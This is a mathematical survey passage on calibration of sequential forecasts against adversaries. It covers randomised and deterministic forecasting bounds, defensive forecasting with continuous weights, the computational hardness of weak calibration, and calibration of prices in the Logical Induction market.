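If the grid stays fixed, an adversary can keep the error per round from reaching zero even if it chooses each outcome before seeing the draw. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, proved this with a new form of the threshold attack. In each round, the forecaster announces a probability distribution over forecasts, the adversary chooses the outcome, and then a random number generator draws the forecast. The adversary has the same information as in the ordinary game.

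V'yugin's adversary makes the day dry if the forecast has more than a 50% chance of being above 0.5, and makes it rain otherwise.

The damage depends on the smallest long-run distance between the values in the forecaster's distribution, which V'yugin calls the level of discreteness, Δ. On a grid of tenths, Δ is 0.1. V'yugin sums the residuals separately for forecasts above 0.5 and for forecasts of 0.5 or less. He proves that if Δ is positive, at least one of the two sums, divided by the number of rounds, has an absolute value of at least Δ/4 infinitely often.

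The proof compares the two sides in a single round. Let a be the highest available forecast that is at most 0.5, and b the lowest one above 0.5. On a rainy day, the forecast has at least a 50% chance of being low, in which case the residual is at least 1 − a. It has at most a 50% chance of being high, in which case the residual is at most 1 − b. On average, the round therefore adds at least (1 − a)/2 − (1 − b)/2 = (b − a)/2 more to the low total than to the high total, and this is at least Δ/2. The same bound holds on dry days. For example, if a forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between 0.5 and 0.6, it rains, which adds an average of 0.25 to the low total and 0.20 to the high one.

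Over T rounds the two totals come to differ by at least about ΔT/2, so at least one of them has size ΔT/4 or more, approximately. The exact calibration error per round is at least the sum of their sizes divided by T, or about Δ/2. On Foster and Hart's grid, Δ/2 is 1/(2N), the error their better variant achieves. Randomising thus reduces the error from one half to half the grid spacing, and the forecaster has to keep refining the grid to reduce it further.

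In 2005, Vovk and Shafer proved a broader theorem that randomised forecasts can pass any countable set of well-behaved statistical tests. V'yugin later showed that the theorem requires forecasts of unlimited precision.

### The price of a finer grid

A finer grid leaves fewer days for each forecast value, so the luck averages out more slowly. Hart's bound is smallest with a grid of about $T^{1/3}$ values, which gives a total error of order $T^{2/3}$. For two decades, nobody could prove that a forecaster can do better, and the best known lower bound was of order √T. The adversary achieves it by tossing a fair coin for each day's weather. The forecaster's best reply is to say 50% every day, but the number of rainy days still differs from T/2 by an amount of order √T.

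Qiao and Valiant (2020), in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, explain why it is hard to raise this lower bound. Suppose the adversary divides the game into $T^{1/3}$ equal periods and raises the chance of rain by the same amount from each period to the next. A forecaster who announces the true chance of rain each day has an expected error of order $T^{2/3}$, but one who announces the overall average every day has an error of only about √T.

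A forecaster can also cover up old errors. In another of their examples, the weather is random for the first third of the game, always rainy for the second third and always dry for the last. Suppose each third lasts 1,000 days and the forecaster says 50% throughout the first. If 480 of those days are rainy, the total at 50% is −20. The forecaster then says 50% on the first 40 days of the rainy spell, though certain that it will rain, and the total returns to zero. If the forecaster says 100% on the remaining rainy days and 0% on the dry ones, the exact calibration error is zero. If more than 500 of the first 1,000 days had been rainy, the forecaster could have used the dry spell in the same way.

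Qiao and Valiant show how the adversary can counter each trick. A forecaster who announces the overall average must go through a period of large error while the weather is still much drier than average. If the error reaches B at any moment, either the positive totals or the negative totals make up at least half of it. If the positive totals do, the adversary makes it rain every day from then on. No residual is negative on a rainy day, so the positive totals can't shrink, and the final error is at least B/2. Otherwise, the adversary keeps every remaining day dry, and the same bound holds.

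The adversary counters cover-ups by choosing the next chance of rain so that old errors can't cancel. If the total error at 50% is positive after a spell of fair coin tosses, the adversary raises the chance of rain to 75%, so that further forecasts of 50% tend to increase the total. If it is negative, the adversary lowers the chance to 25%. By combining these methods, Qiao and Valiant proved that an adversary can force an expected error of order $T^{0.528}$, the first lower bound of higher order than √T.

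### The sign-preservation game

Their proof reduces the forecasting problem to a game called sign preservation, played on a row of n empty cells. In each round, one player, the pointer, picks an empty cell. The other player, the labeler, removes every minus sign to the left of that cell and every plus sign to its right, then puts a plus or a minus in the cell. The pointer tries to maximise the number of signs on the board at the end, and the labeler tries to minimise it.

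The pointer stands for the adversary and the labeler for the forecaster. The cells are ranges of probability in order from 0 to 1, and pointing at a cell means setting the chance of rain there. A plus stands for a positive residual total at some forecast value, and a minus for a negative one. Signs are removed when the forecaster covers up past errors. If the chance of rain is 70%, a forecaster with a negative total at 50% can repeat that forecast until the total is near zero, which removes a minus to the left of the chosen cell. Repeating a 90% forecast can likewise remove a plus to the right.

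After each removal, only pluses remain to the left of the chosen cell and only minuses to its right. The pointer can avoid losing signs by always picking a cell between the last plus and the first minus, but this gap soon closes. On a board of seven cells, the pointer picks cell 4. If the labeler puts a plus there, the pointer picks cell 6. A minus in cell 6 leaves only cell 5 in the gap, and a plus leaves only cell 7. The pointer picks that cell and ends up with three signs. Doubling the size of the board adds only about one more sign, so the pointer has to lose some signs to end up with many.

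Dagan and colleagues let the pointer reuse a cell after its sign is removed and let the labeler choose which of the removable signs to take away. They showed that this version of the game yields better forecasters as well as stronger adversaries. If the labeler can always limit the pointer to about $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ signs in n rounds on n cells, for some fixed ε > 0, then some forecaster has an expected error of order $T^{2/3-\varepsilon/18}$. If the pointer could instead keep a constant fraction of n signs, the adversary could force an error of about $T^{2/3}$, and the old upper bound would be essentially the best possible.

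Dagan and colleagues proved that the pointer can't. Their labeler splits the board into halves, each half into halves, and so on, and tracks how often the pointer visits each part. When a move into the right half removes many minuses from the left half, the labeler can place more minuses from then on, which limits the number of pluses. This gave the first improvement on the exponent 2/3, though the proof did not establish how large the improvement was. They also raised the lower bound to $T^{0.54389}$, using only an oblivious adversary.

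Their upper bound used the same minimax step as Hart's proof, so it did not give an efficient way to forecast. Zhang gave one in July 2026. Because the true chance of rain is unknown, Zhang's forecaster runs the procedure of Dagan and colleagues on estimates of it. A correction based on Blackwell's theorem limits the harm from wrong estimates. The running time is of order $T^{7/2}\log T$. This is efficient in theory, but 1,000 rounds would take hundreds of billions of steps if the constant is near one.

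In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3, in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*. They simplified the labeler's strategy enough to search for good parameters by computer, and obtained an upper bound of order $T^{0.662942288}$. For a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, this lowers the upper bound only from 10,000 to about 9,500, while the lower bound of Dagan and colleagues is about 1,800. Nobody knows where between these two bounds the best achievable error lies. For smooth calibration error, Ji and Gu list an upper bound of order √T, or about 1,000 by the same calculation.

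## Deterministic forecasts that pass continuous tests, 2004 to 2012

Randomising doesn't help a forecaster who must publish each forecast before people act on it. In *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, first presented in 2004, Kakade and Foster (2008) kept the forecasts deterministic and public and changed the test. They proved that some deterministic forecaster passes the new test on every sequence of outcomes, even though an adversary can compute each forecast in advance.

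### Weights that change gradually

For any one group of forecasts, exact calibration error, Dawid's window and fixed bins count a day's residual either in full or not at all. Kakade and Foster instead multiply each residual by a weight w(p_t) between 0 and 1 that depends on the forecast. The weight must be a Lipschitz function, which means that for some fixed number L, the weights of two forecasts p and q never differ by more than L × |p − q|. A forecaster is weakly calibrated if, for every such function w and every sequence of outcomes,

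$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w(p_t)\,(x_t-p_t)\;\to\;0 .$$

One possible weight is 1 at a forecast of 30% and falls linearly to 0 at 25% and 35%. This is Dawid's window with sloping sides. A forecast of 34.9% has a weight of 0.02 and one of 35.1% has a weight of 0, so a small change in the forecast changes the weight only slightly.

Weak calibration is a condition on the long run, and it takes one weight function at a time. Smooth calibration error turns the same idea into a score for a finite record by looking for the most damaging weight:

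$$\mathrm{smCE}=\max_{f}\left|\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(p_t)\,(x_t-p_t)\right|$$

Here f ranges over all functions with values between −1 and 1 that are 1-Lipschitz, meaning that f(p) and f(q) differ by at most |p − q|. Some papers, including *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025), allow only values between 0 and 1, which can reduce the score by at most a factor of two.

Foster and Hart point out that a forecaster can answer the threshold attack by alternating between 49.99% and 50.01%. Rain follows each 49.99% and a dry day follows each 50.01%, so the residuals are +0.5001 and −0.5001, and the exact calibration error is 0.5001 per round. But if the weight function f is 1-Lipschitz, f(0.4999) and f(0.5001) differ by at most 0.0002, so each pair of days adds at most 0.5001 × 0.0002, or about 0.0001, to the smooth error. The attack therefore works only against a test that can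 give the two forecasts substantially different weights.

Bad forecasts still get a large error under the smooth score. Forecasting 50% every day is the best reply to the attack under the exact score, but it makes every day dry. Taking f equal to −1 everywhere then gives a smooth error of T/2. The alternating forecaster succeeds only because it knows which attack is coming. To guarantee success against every adversary, a forecaster needs a general procedure.

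### Forecasting where past errors balance

In 2005, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, published a procedure that uses only the forecaster's own past errors. Let w(p, q) measure how close two forecasts are, with w(p, p) = 1 and smaller values for forecasts further apart. Before round t, the forecaster computes, for any candidate forecast p,

$$S(p)=\sum_{s<t} w(p,p_s)\,(x_s-p_s).$$

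This is the sum of all past residuals, weighted by how close each past forecast was to p. If S(p) is positive, it has rained more often than forecasts near p implied, so those forecasts were too low. If S(p) is negative, they were too high. In the form that Perdomo and Recht give, the forecaster then follows three rules:

1. If S(1) is zero or more, forecast 1.
2. Otherwise, if S(0) is zero or less, forecast 0.
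3. Otherwise, forecast a value p at which S(p) = 0.

The third rule applies only when S is positive at 0 and negative at 1. Since w is continuous, S is too, so it must cross zero somewhere in between. The 1954 proof that a correct public prediction exists used the same argument, but it required the public's reaction to be continuous. Here the adversary's reaction can be discontinuous, because the argument is applied to S, the forecaster's own record of errors.

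With these rules, the new residual multiplied by S(p_t) is never positive, even if the adversary sees the forecast before choosing the outcome. After a forecast of 1, the residual is 0 or −1, and S(1) is not negative. After a forecast of 0, the residual is 0 or +1, and S(0) is not positive. In the third case, S(p_t) is zero, so the product is zero.

Vovk and colleagues present this as a betting game. A gambler called Skeptic tries to discredit the forecaster by betting at the odds the forecasts imply. If Skeptic stakes S on rain at a forecast of p, the gain is S × (x − p). Before each round, Skeptic must announce the stake for every possible forecast, and the stake must vary continuously with the forecast. The forecaster can then use the same three rules to keep Skeptic's capital from ever growing. So any continuous strategy for betting against bad forecasts gives a method for making forecasts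 that withstand it. Vovk and colleagues conjectured that every natural result of classical probability theory corresponds to a continuous strategy for Skeptic.

A Skeptic with a discontinuous strategy could win. Suppose the stake is +1 for forecasts below 0.5 and −1 for the rest. The stake is never zero, and an adversary who runs the threshold attack gives Skeptic a profit of at least 0.5 in every round.

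According to *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007), Levin essentially introduced the continuous version of defensive forecasting, and Kakade and Foster later rediscovered it, as did Vovk's group.

The method gives informative forecasts only if the weight depends on the forecast. If w is 1 for every pair of forecasts, S is the sum of all past residuals, and the method forecasts only 0 or 1. Perdomo and Recht show that, with a first forecast of 0 and ties resolved in favour of 0, it predicts with certainty that each day's weather will match the previous day's. Its average forecast matches the share of rainy days to within 1/T, which is almost as good as possible, but it is wrong nearly every day if rainy and dry days alternate.

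### Why the error shrinks like 1/√T

The proof is short for the tent-shaped weight w(p, q) = max(0, 1 − |p − q|/0.2), which is 1 for equal forecasts and 0 for forecasts at least 0.2 apart. Let r_t stand for the residual x_t − p_t, and define

$$V_T=\sum_{s=1}^{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w(p_s,p_t)\,r_s\,r_t .$$

Round t adds 2r_t S(p_t) + r_t² to this sum. The forecaster's rules keep the first term at zero or below, and the second is at most 1, so V_T is at most T.

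To see what V_T measures, draw a window of width 0.2 around each of two forecasts. The share of one window that the other covers is exactly the tent weight. For example, the windows around 0.4 and 0.5 overlap by half, and w(0.4, 0.5) = 0.5. It follows that

$$V_T=\frac{1}{0.2}\int G(u)^2\,du,$$

where G(u) is the plain sum of the residuals on all days with a forecast within 0.1 of u. Since V_T is at most T, the integral is at most 0.2T. The centre u runs from −0.1 to 1.1, a length of 1.2, so the average of G(u)² over all window positions is at most T/6. The typical total in a window is therefore at most about 0.41√T. Over 10,000 rounds this comes to 41, or 0.004 per round.

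Each window is a bin with sharp edges, so the adversary can still make the total large in any one window by putting the cut-off at its edge. But the bound rules out large totals at many window positions at once.

Covering every Lipschitz weight takes a different choice of w. Perdomo and Recht use one that Vovk worked out in 2007:

$$k(p,q)=\tfrac12\min(p,q)^2+\tfrac12\min(1-p,\,1-q)^2+\tfrac56 .$$

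The three rules and the first half of the proof stay the same, except that k(p, p) can be as large as 4/3, so V_T is at most 4T/3. The reason for this particular formula is an inequality that holds for every weight function f with a finite norm:

$$\left|\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(p_t)\,r_t\right|\le \|f\|\sqrt{V_T},\qquad \|f\|^2=\Big(\int_0^1 f\Big)^2+\int_0^1 (f')^2 .$$

If f is 1-Lipschitz with values between −1 and 1, both terms of the squared norm are at most 1, so the norm is at most √2. The smooth calibration error is then at most √(8T/3), or about 1.63√T, and the error per round is at most 1.63/√T. (Perdomo and Recht print the slightly smaller bound √(2T), but the quantities they list multiply out to √(8T/3).)

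The same inequality gives a weaker guarantee as a test gets sharper. For a weight that falls linearly from 1 to 0 between 0.45 and 0.55, the squared norm is 0.25 + 10, and the bound on the error per round drops below 0.01 after about 137,000 rounds. If the weight falls between 0.4995 and 0.5005 instead, the squared norm is about 1,000, and the bound takes over 13 million rounds to drop that low. A weight that jumps from 1 to 0 at a single point has an infinite norm, so the inequality gives no bound. No useful bound is possible in that case, because the threshold attack defeats every deterministic forecaster on that test.

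### The threshold attack, round by round

With the tent weight of width 0.2 on each side, the forecaster can easily find a zero of S by hand. The forecaster starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and tries the midpoint. If S is zero there, the search stops. Otherwise, it continues in the upper half if S is positive and in the lower half if S is negative.

| Round | Forecast | Outcome | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
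| 1 | 1 | dry | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | rain | +1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | dry | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.25 | rain | +0.75 |
| 5 | 0.390 | rain | +0.610 |
| 6 | 0.459 | rain | +0.541 |
| 7 | 0.75 | dry | −0.75 |
| 8 | 0.556 | dry | −0.556 |
| 9 | 0.482 | rain | +0.518 |
| 10 | 0.532 | dry | −0.532 |
| 11 | 0.490 | rain | +0.510 |
| 12 | 0.523 | dry | −0.523 |

In round 1 there are no past errors, so S is zero everywhere and the first rule gives a forecast of 1. The day is dry, which makes S(1) negative but leaves S(0) at zero, so the second forecast is 0. The second day is rainy, so S is now +1 at 0 and −1 at 1, and the forecaster has to search. At 0.5 both past forecasts are too far away to count, so S is zero and the search stops at once.

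In round 5, the midpoint 0.5 has S = −0.5 because of the dry day in round 3, and 0.25 has S = +0.75 because of the rain in round 4. Between them, the two influences balance where

$$0.75\left(1-\frac{p-0.25}{0.2}\right)=0.5\left(1-\frac{0.5-p}{0.2}\right),$$

which gives p = 0.39.

By round 7, three rainy days in a row have made S positive at 0.5, so the search moves to the upper half and tries 0.75. No past forecast lies within 0.2 of that value, so S is zero there and the search ends. The proof works with any zero, including another at about 0.563. A forecaster that has made few forecasts near some value may have to try it.

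From round 9 on, the forecasts alternate between the two sides of 0.5. The last four contribute 2.08 to the exact calibration error. Under any 1-Lipschitz weight they contribute at most about 0.07, because they lie within 0.05 of each other and their residuals nearly cancel. Vovk and colleagues ran Dawid's attack against a version of their forecaster that combines arbitrarily narrow weights, and concluded that its forecasts must tend to 0.5. Rain still follows every forecast below 0.5, and a dry day follows every forecast above it. But an observer who can read the forecasts only to a finite number of decimal places will eventually be unable to tell the two groups apart.

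The defensive forecaster does even better against a public that reacts continuously. In the bridge example, the radio station's corrections never settled. The defensive forecaster, which scores itself on the share of drivers, announces 100%, then 0%, then 50%, and stays at 50% because that forecast comes true. It settles unusually quickly here because the example is symmetric.

### Private rounding

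Kakade and Foster's own procedure, "Forecast the Fixed Point", works on a grid. For rain forecasts, it divides each day's residual between the two grid values on either side of the forecast, in proportion to how close they are. On a grid of tenths, a forecast of 0.46 sends 40% of its residual to 0.4 and 60% to 0.5. The procedure then connects the total residuals at neighbouring grid values with straight lines and forecasts a point where the line crosses zero.

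In the example of Foster and Hart's randomised forecaster, the totals were +3 at 0.4 and −2 at 0.5. The line between them crosses zero at 0.46, so the deterministic forecaster announces 0.46. Foster and Hart's forecaster chooses randomly between 0.4 and 0.5, and its average forecast is also 0.46.

A user who wants forecasts calibrated in the older, standard sense can therefore add the randomness when rounding. On seeing 0.46, for example, the user privately rounds it to 0.4 with probability 0.4 and to 0.5 with probability 0.6. Kakade and Foster prove that, for any weakly calibrated forecaster, forecasts rounded in this way are calibrated in the standard sense, up to an error no larger than the grid spacing. In their example, the forecaster announces 0.8606, and a user who rounds to two decimals takes 0.87 with probability 0.06 and 0.86 otherwise. A finer grid gives a smaller long-run error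 but takes longer to reach it. With about $T^{1/3}$ grid values, the exact calibration error of the rounded forecasts is of order $T^{2/3}$, the same as in Hart's bound.

This solves the publication problem for adversaries who respond to the public number. An adversary who sees a forecast of 0.46 knows roughly which number each user will act on, but not precisely enough to run the threshold attack. It must not learn how a user's rounding came out, because it could then run the attack on that user's rounded numbers.

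### Laplace's rule in lengthening spells

Under the threshold attack, even Laplace's rule has a small smooth calibration error, because its forecasts and the share of rainy days both settle at 0.5. The following example, worked out here from the definitions, shows that a sensible method can still fail under this softer score.

Suppose the weather alternates between dry and rainy spells, each as long as the whole record before it. A dry spell then halves the overall share of rainy days, and a rainy spell moves it halfway towards 1. The share soon swings between 1/3 at the end of each dry spell and 2/3 at the end of each rainy one. Laplace's rule forecasts roughly the share so far, so its forecasts cover the same range. They fall throughout each dry spell but remain far too high, and rise throughout each rainy spell but remain too low.

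A record that ends after T days with a dry spell contains about T/3 rainy days, all in the first half. On each day t in the second half, the forecast is therefore about T/(3t) and the residual is about −T/(3t). The residuals from day T/2 to day T add up to −(T/3) ln 2, or about −0.231T. In the rainy spell before it, the residuals are positive and add up to half as much. Each earlier spell also contributes half as much as the one after it, with the opposite sign.

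| Spell | Days | Forecasts | Sum of residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last, dry | T/2 to T | 2/3 down to 1/3 | −0.231T |
| Second to last, rainy | T/4 to T/2 | 1/3 up to 2/3 | +0.116T |
| Third to last, dry | T/8 to T/4 | 2/3 down to 1/3 | −0.058T |
| Fourth to last, rainy | T/16 to T/8 | 1/3 up to 2/3 | +0.029T |

The whole series adds up to −(2/9) ln 2 × T, or −0.154T. A weight of −1 on every day is 1-Lipschitz, so the smooth calibration error is at least 0.154 per round. No other weighting gives a larger error, because the negative residuals outweigh the positive ones at every forecast between 1/3 and 2/3, and moving the weight at any of these forecasts closer to 0 lowers the total. At the end of each rainy spell the residuals have the opposite signs but the error is the same, and it does not shrink as the record grows.

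A constant weight gives about the mildest test possible, since it only compares the average forecast, here about 49%, with the share of rainy days, 33%. Laplace's rule fails this test because it doesn't correct for its own past errors. The defensive forecaster makes that correction, and its error bound holds for any weather, including this. After about a million days, its smooth calibration error is at most about 1,700, compared with about 160,000 for Laplace's rule.

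Vovk and colleagues compared defensive forecasting with Laplace's rule in a small simulation. They used a bell-shaped weight that is close to zero for forecasts more than a few percentage points apart. On 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the two sets of forecasts were almost indistinguishable. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. Laplace's rule can only change slowly in such a case, and its forecasts fell to about 25% by the end of the zeros and returned to about 50% by the end of the ones. The defensive forecasts fell fairly quickly once the zeros began. When the ones began, the defensive forecasts rose towards 100% but lingered around 50%, where the forecaster had a long and well-balanced record.

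Defensive forecasts can also take account of conditions on the day. Vovk and colleagues let the weight depend on how similar two days are, for example in season or air pressure, as well as on how close their forecasts are. The forecaster then corrects for errors made on similar days with similar forecasts. This partly answers the old complaint that a calibrated forecaster may know nothing about the weather. Perdomo and Recht add terms to the weight that make the forecasts smoothly calibrated and also keep their squared error nearly as low as that of the best linear formula of a given size, chosen with hindsight. This guarantee is weak if no linear formula predicts the weather well.

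### Many possible outcomes

When the only outcomes are rain and no rain, this takes little computation. Halving the search interval twenty times locates the forecast to within a millionth. Even a forecaster who recomputes every sum from scratch calculates only about ten million weights over 1,000 rounds.

The existence results also hold for more than two outcomes. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* extends the method to forecasts with several categories, and *Predictions as statements and decisions* gives a more general version, which Takemura first obtained in 2004. But the forecast is then a list of probabilities rather than a single number, so halving an interval no longer finds a zero, and Kakade and Foster rely on Brouwer's theorem instead. Their grid, in steps of 10%, grows from 11 possible forecasts for two outcomes to 66 for three and 92,378 for ten. In their error bound,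 the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy rises in proportion to the number of grid points.

Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, gave a reason to think that no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth. Their argument uses the game-theoretic idea of a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy, which may be random, is a best response to the others'. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, but computing one seems to be hard, even for two players.

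Kakade and Foster had already connected equilibria with public forecasts. In their model, a weakly calibrated forecaster announces in every round how likely each combination of the players' actions is. Each player rounds the forecast privately and plays a best response to what it implies about the others. A forecast f therefore leads to a distribution of play, π(f). If the forecaster keeps using forecasts near f, weak calibration requires f to be close to π(f). Such a fixed point is an approximate Nash equilibrium, because every player is responding well to what the others do. So in the long run, most of the public forecasts lie close to an equilibrium, even though the forecaster doesn't need to know the players' payoffs.

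Hazan and Kakade turn this into an algorithm for finding equilibria. For a game in which two players have d actions each, the algorithm runs a weakly calibrated forecaster on the d² possible pairs of actions. In each round, simulated players respond to the forecast, and the pair of actions they choose becomes the outcome. After the last round, the algorithm picks one round at random and returns the players' responses to that round's forecast, after a random rounding.

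As in the threshold attack, a tiny change in the forecast can switch a player's best response from one action to another, and a response that jumps need not have a fixed point. Hazan and Kakade therefore average each player's best response over all forecasts within a small distance δ of the announced one. The averaged response changes gradually with the forecast, and using it lowers the player's expected payoff by at most 2dδ when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. With probability greater than 1/2, the algorithm then returns an approximate equilibrium, and the approximation improves as the forecaster's calibration error falls.

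A fast forecaster would therefore give a fast way to find approximate equilibria. The class PPAD consists of the problems that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, and computer scientists widely believe that randomised algorithms cannot solve all of them in polynomial time. Hazan and Kakade proved that randomised algorithms could do so if, for some constant c > 0, a weakly calibrated forecaster reached an error of $\varepsilon^c$ on a grid of precision ε, for every ε, in total time polynomial in d and 1/ε.

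The theorem concerns total computing time over all rounds, so a forecaster can't get around it by using many quick rounds instead of a few slow ones. But it depends on the unproved belief about PPAD, and it applies only as the number of outcomes, d, grows. It therefore doesn't cover forecasts of rainy or dry days, where d stays at two. It also doesn't limit how well calibrated a forecaster with unlimited computing time can be.

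Foster and Hart conclude from the connection with fixed points that, with many outcomes, forecasts that remain reliable after publication must in general take more computation than forecasts kept secret until the outcome is settled. A forecaster who is smoothly calibrated even when its forecasts leak can find approximate fixed points of any continuous function by forecasting an opponent who applies that function to each forecast. Procedures based on Blackwell's theorem, which keep their draws hidden, only have to find fixed points of linear functions, which is much easier.

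## A market that prices statements about its own prices, 2016

The threshold attack also appears in mathematical logic, where a statement can refer to its own probability. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) encountered it in *Logical Induction* while looking for a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Their example is a statement that is true exactly when its own market price is below 50 cents. Here the statement's definition, not an adversary, determines the outcome, but the rule is the same.

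### Prices for unproved statements

Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematical truths. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. A conclusion must be at least as probable as whatever it follows from, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. People who haven't computed the digit can't meet this standard, and neither can any computer with limited time.

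Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false, so a price of 30 cents stands for a probability of 30%. Each day an algorithm sets the prices, traders buy or sell at them, and a slow theorem-prover adds to a public list of proved statements.

A trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited amount. The trader's holdings are valued under every assignment of "true" and "false" that the list of proofs has not yet ruled out, and these valuations must never fall below some fixed level but have no upper limit. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if shares paid out only on proof, a statement's price would merely be the probability that it is provable. Valuing the holdings under all the remaining assignments gives sensible prices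 even to statements that nobody can ever prove or disprove.

A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to prepare its order for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The paper's main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for any such list of proofs.

### A trader that switches abruptly

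Gödel's diagonal lemma, a standard tool of logic, guarantees that for each day t there is a statement that is true if and only if its own price on day t is below a cut-off c. Suppose c is 0.5, and a trader buys one share if the price is below 0.5 and sells one share otherwise. This trader gains at least 50 cents at every possible price, as does Skeptic, the gambler in defensive forecasting, when using the same abrupt strategy.

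Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's order to be a continuous function of the prices. Traders must write their orders as formulas that combine prices and fixed rational numbers by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two values, and a restricted form of division that never divides by a number below 1. A trader can still come close to the abrupt rule, for example by buying one share at any price up to 0.49, selling one share at any price from 0.51, and letting the order fall in a straight line in between. But the order must then pass through zero, so at a price of 0.50 the trader neither buys nor sells.

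To show that a suitable price always exists, the proof adds the trader's order to the price and cuts the result off at 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{fix}(p)=\max\bigl(0,\ \min(1,\ p+\text{order}(p))\bigr)$$

If the order is continuous, so is this function, and Brouwer's theorem gives a price that the function leaves unchanged, as it did for public predictions in 1954. At that price the trader either does nothing, buys at $1 or sells at $0, and none of these can make a profit. For the abrupt trader, fix(p) is 1 below 0.5 and 0 from 0.5 upwards. The drivers who all had the same limit of 50% reacted in exactly this way, and no forecast was correct for them.

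The market needs Brouwer's theorem because it prices many statements at once, and an order for one may depend on the prices of the others. An approximate fixed point is enough, so the algorithm tries rational prices one after another until it finds some at which the order for day n can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true. The total gain over all days then stays below $1.

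This deals with one trader, but there are infinitely many. The algorithm bundles them into a single large trader, activating one more each day. It limits each trader to a budget and gives less weight to traders further down the list. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the bundle could too. The bundle's order is continuous because it is a sum of continuous orders, so the algorithm can set prices against it. Defensive forecasting also requires Skeptic's stakes to be continuous.

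### Too close to call

By the paper's Paradox Resistance theorem, for any rational cut-off c strictly between 0 and 1, the price of the day-t statement on day t converges to c as t grows.

With a cut-off of 80 cents, traders buy below 80 and sell above it, and continuity means that each stops at some price. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that the market price settles so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on. To such a trader, the price looks 80% likely to be just below the cut-off and 20% likely to be at or above it. If "below" looked more likely, a share would be worth more than 80 cents and traders would buy. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the continuity requirement as a limit on precision, since a small enough change in the prices a trader sees makes no real difference to its order.

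They compare this to a friend with a very precise brain scanner asking you how likely it is that, at 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. Becoming confident that the claim is true gives you a reason to doubt it, and doubting it gives you a reason to believe it. By 10 a.m. your belief is so close to 80% that you can't guess which side of it the scanner will show.

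The prices still do badly on the exact score. Suppose 80% of the statements turn out true. The residual is about +0.2 on days when the statement is true and about −0.8 on the other days, so the exact calibration error is about 0.32 per day. On the smooth score, the positive and negative residuals almost cancel, because 0.8 × 0.2 equals 0.2 × 0.8.

A trader fast enough to compute the day's price for itself could beat the market even if its orders had to be continuous. It could work out which side of the cut-off the price will fall on and submit a plain order to buy or to sell. A plain order is continuous because it doesn't depend on the price, and it would win every time. So no efficient trader can compute a logical inductor's prices in time. Defensive forecasting works even against an adversary that computes every forecast, but a logical inductor's guarantee covers only traders with less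 computing power than the market.

### Ramps instead of cut-offs

Testing a market's calibration means picking out the days on which the price fell in some range, say between 75 and 85 cents. A hard-edged range would bring the jump back, so Garrabrant and colleagues use what they call a continuous threshold indicator. For a ramp of width δ, it is

$$\mathrm{Ind}_\delta(x>y)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } x\le y\\ (x-y)/\delta & \text{if } y<x\le y+\delta\\ 1 & \text{if } x>y+\delta.\end{cases}$$

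The indicator for x < y is the mirror image, and the indicator for a range from a to b is the smaller of the two. With a range from 0.75 to 0.85 and ramps of width 0.01, a price of 0.755 has a weight of 0.5 and a price of 0.80 has a weight of 1. Any price outside the range has a weight of 0 because the ramps lie inside it.

The calibration theorem, Recurring Calibration, concerns a list with one statement for each day. Let p_t be the price of the day-t statement on day t, let x_t be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and let w_t be the indicator's weight for p_t. The weighted share of true statements after n days is

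$$F_n=\frac{\sum_{t\le n} w_t\,x_t}{\sum_{t\le n} w_t}.$$

If F_n converges, its limit lies between a and b. So if the market keeps giving prices near 80%, and the share of true statements among them settles down, it settles near 80%. The theorem has these conditions:

- An efficient program can write out the list of statements, though it need not be able to tell which are true.
- Each statement is decidable, meaning that the axioms either prove it or refute it.
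- The edges a and b are rational, and an efficient program can compute the ramp widths, which may change from day to day.
- The weights add up to infinity, so the market doesn't stop using prices in the range.

Weak calibration divides by the number of rounds, so errors in a range of forecasts eventually stop mattering if that range comes up ever more rarely. Here the divisor is the total weight, so a range still counts even if the market uses it on a shrinking fraction of days.

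The theorem follows from a more general one, Recurring Unbiasedness, which allows any weights between 0 and 1 that an efficient trader could compute continuously from the history of prices. If the prices were too low on a weighted average from some day on, traders could make a steady return by buying small amounts in proportion to the weights. The narrower theorem needs ramps because the traders' orders, and therefore the weights, have to be continuous. A reasoner can cheat by quoting 80% for statements it knows to be true in order to repair a poor record at 80%, but under the general theorem, a weighting that singles out those statements would reveal the bias.

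The theorem would be false if its price ranges had hard edges, as the self-referring statements show. Each of these statements is true if its price is below the cut-off c. In a range that ends at c, 100% of the statements are therefore true, although every price is below c.

With ramps the share is still 100%, so the theorem can hold only if its last condition fails and the weights have a finite sum. For ramps of fixed width, this means that the amount by which prices fall short of c shrinks to zero. The same argument, applied to a range that starts at c, shows that the amount by which prices exceed c also shrinks to zero. Together, these results give Paradox Resistance. The ramps may also get steeper over time. If their width halves every day, the weights must still have a finite sum, so the gap between the price and c eventually becomes much smaller than $2^{-t}$.

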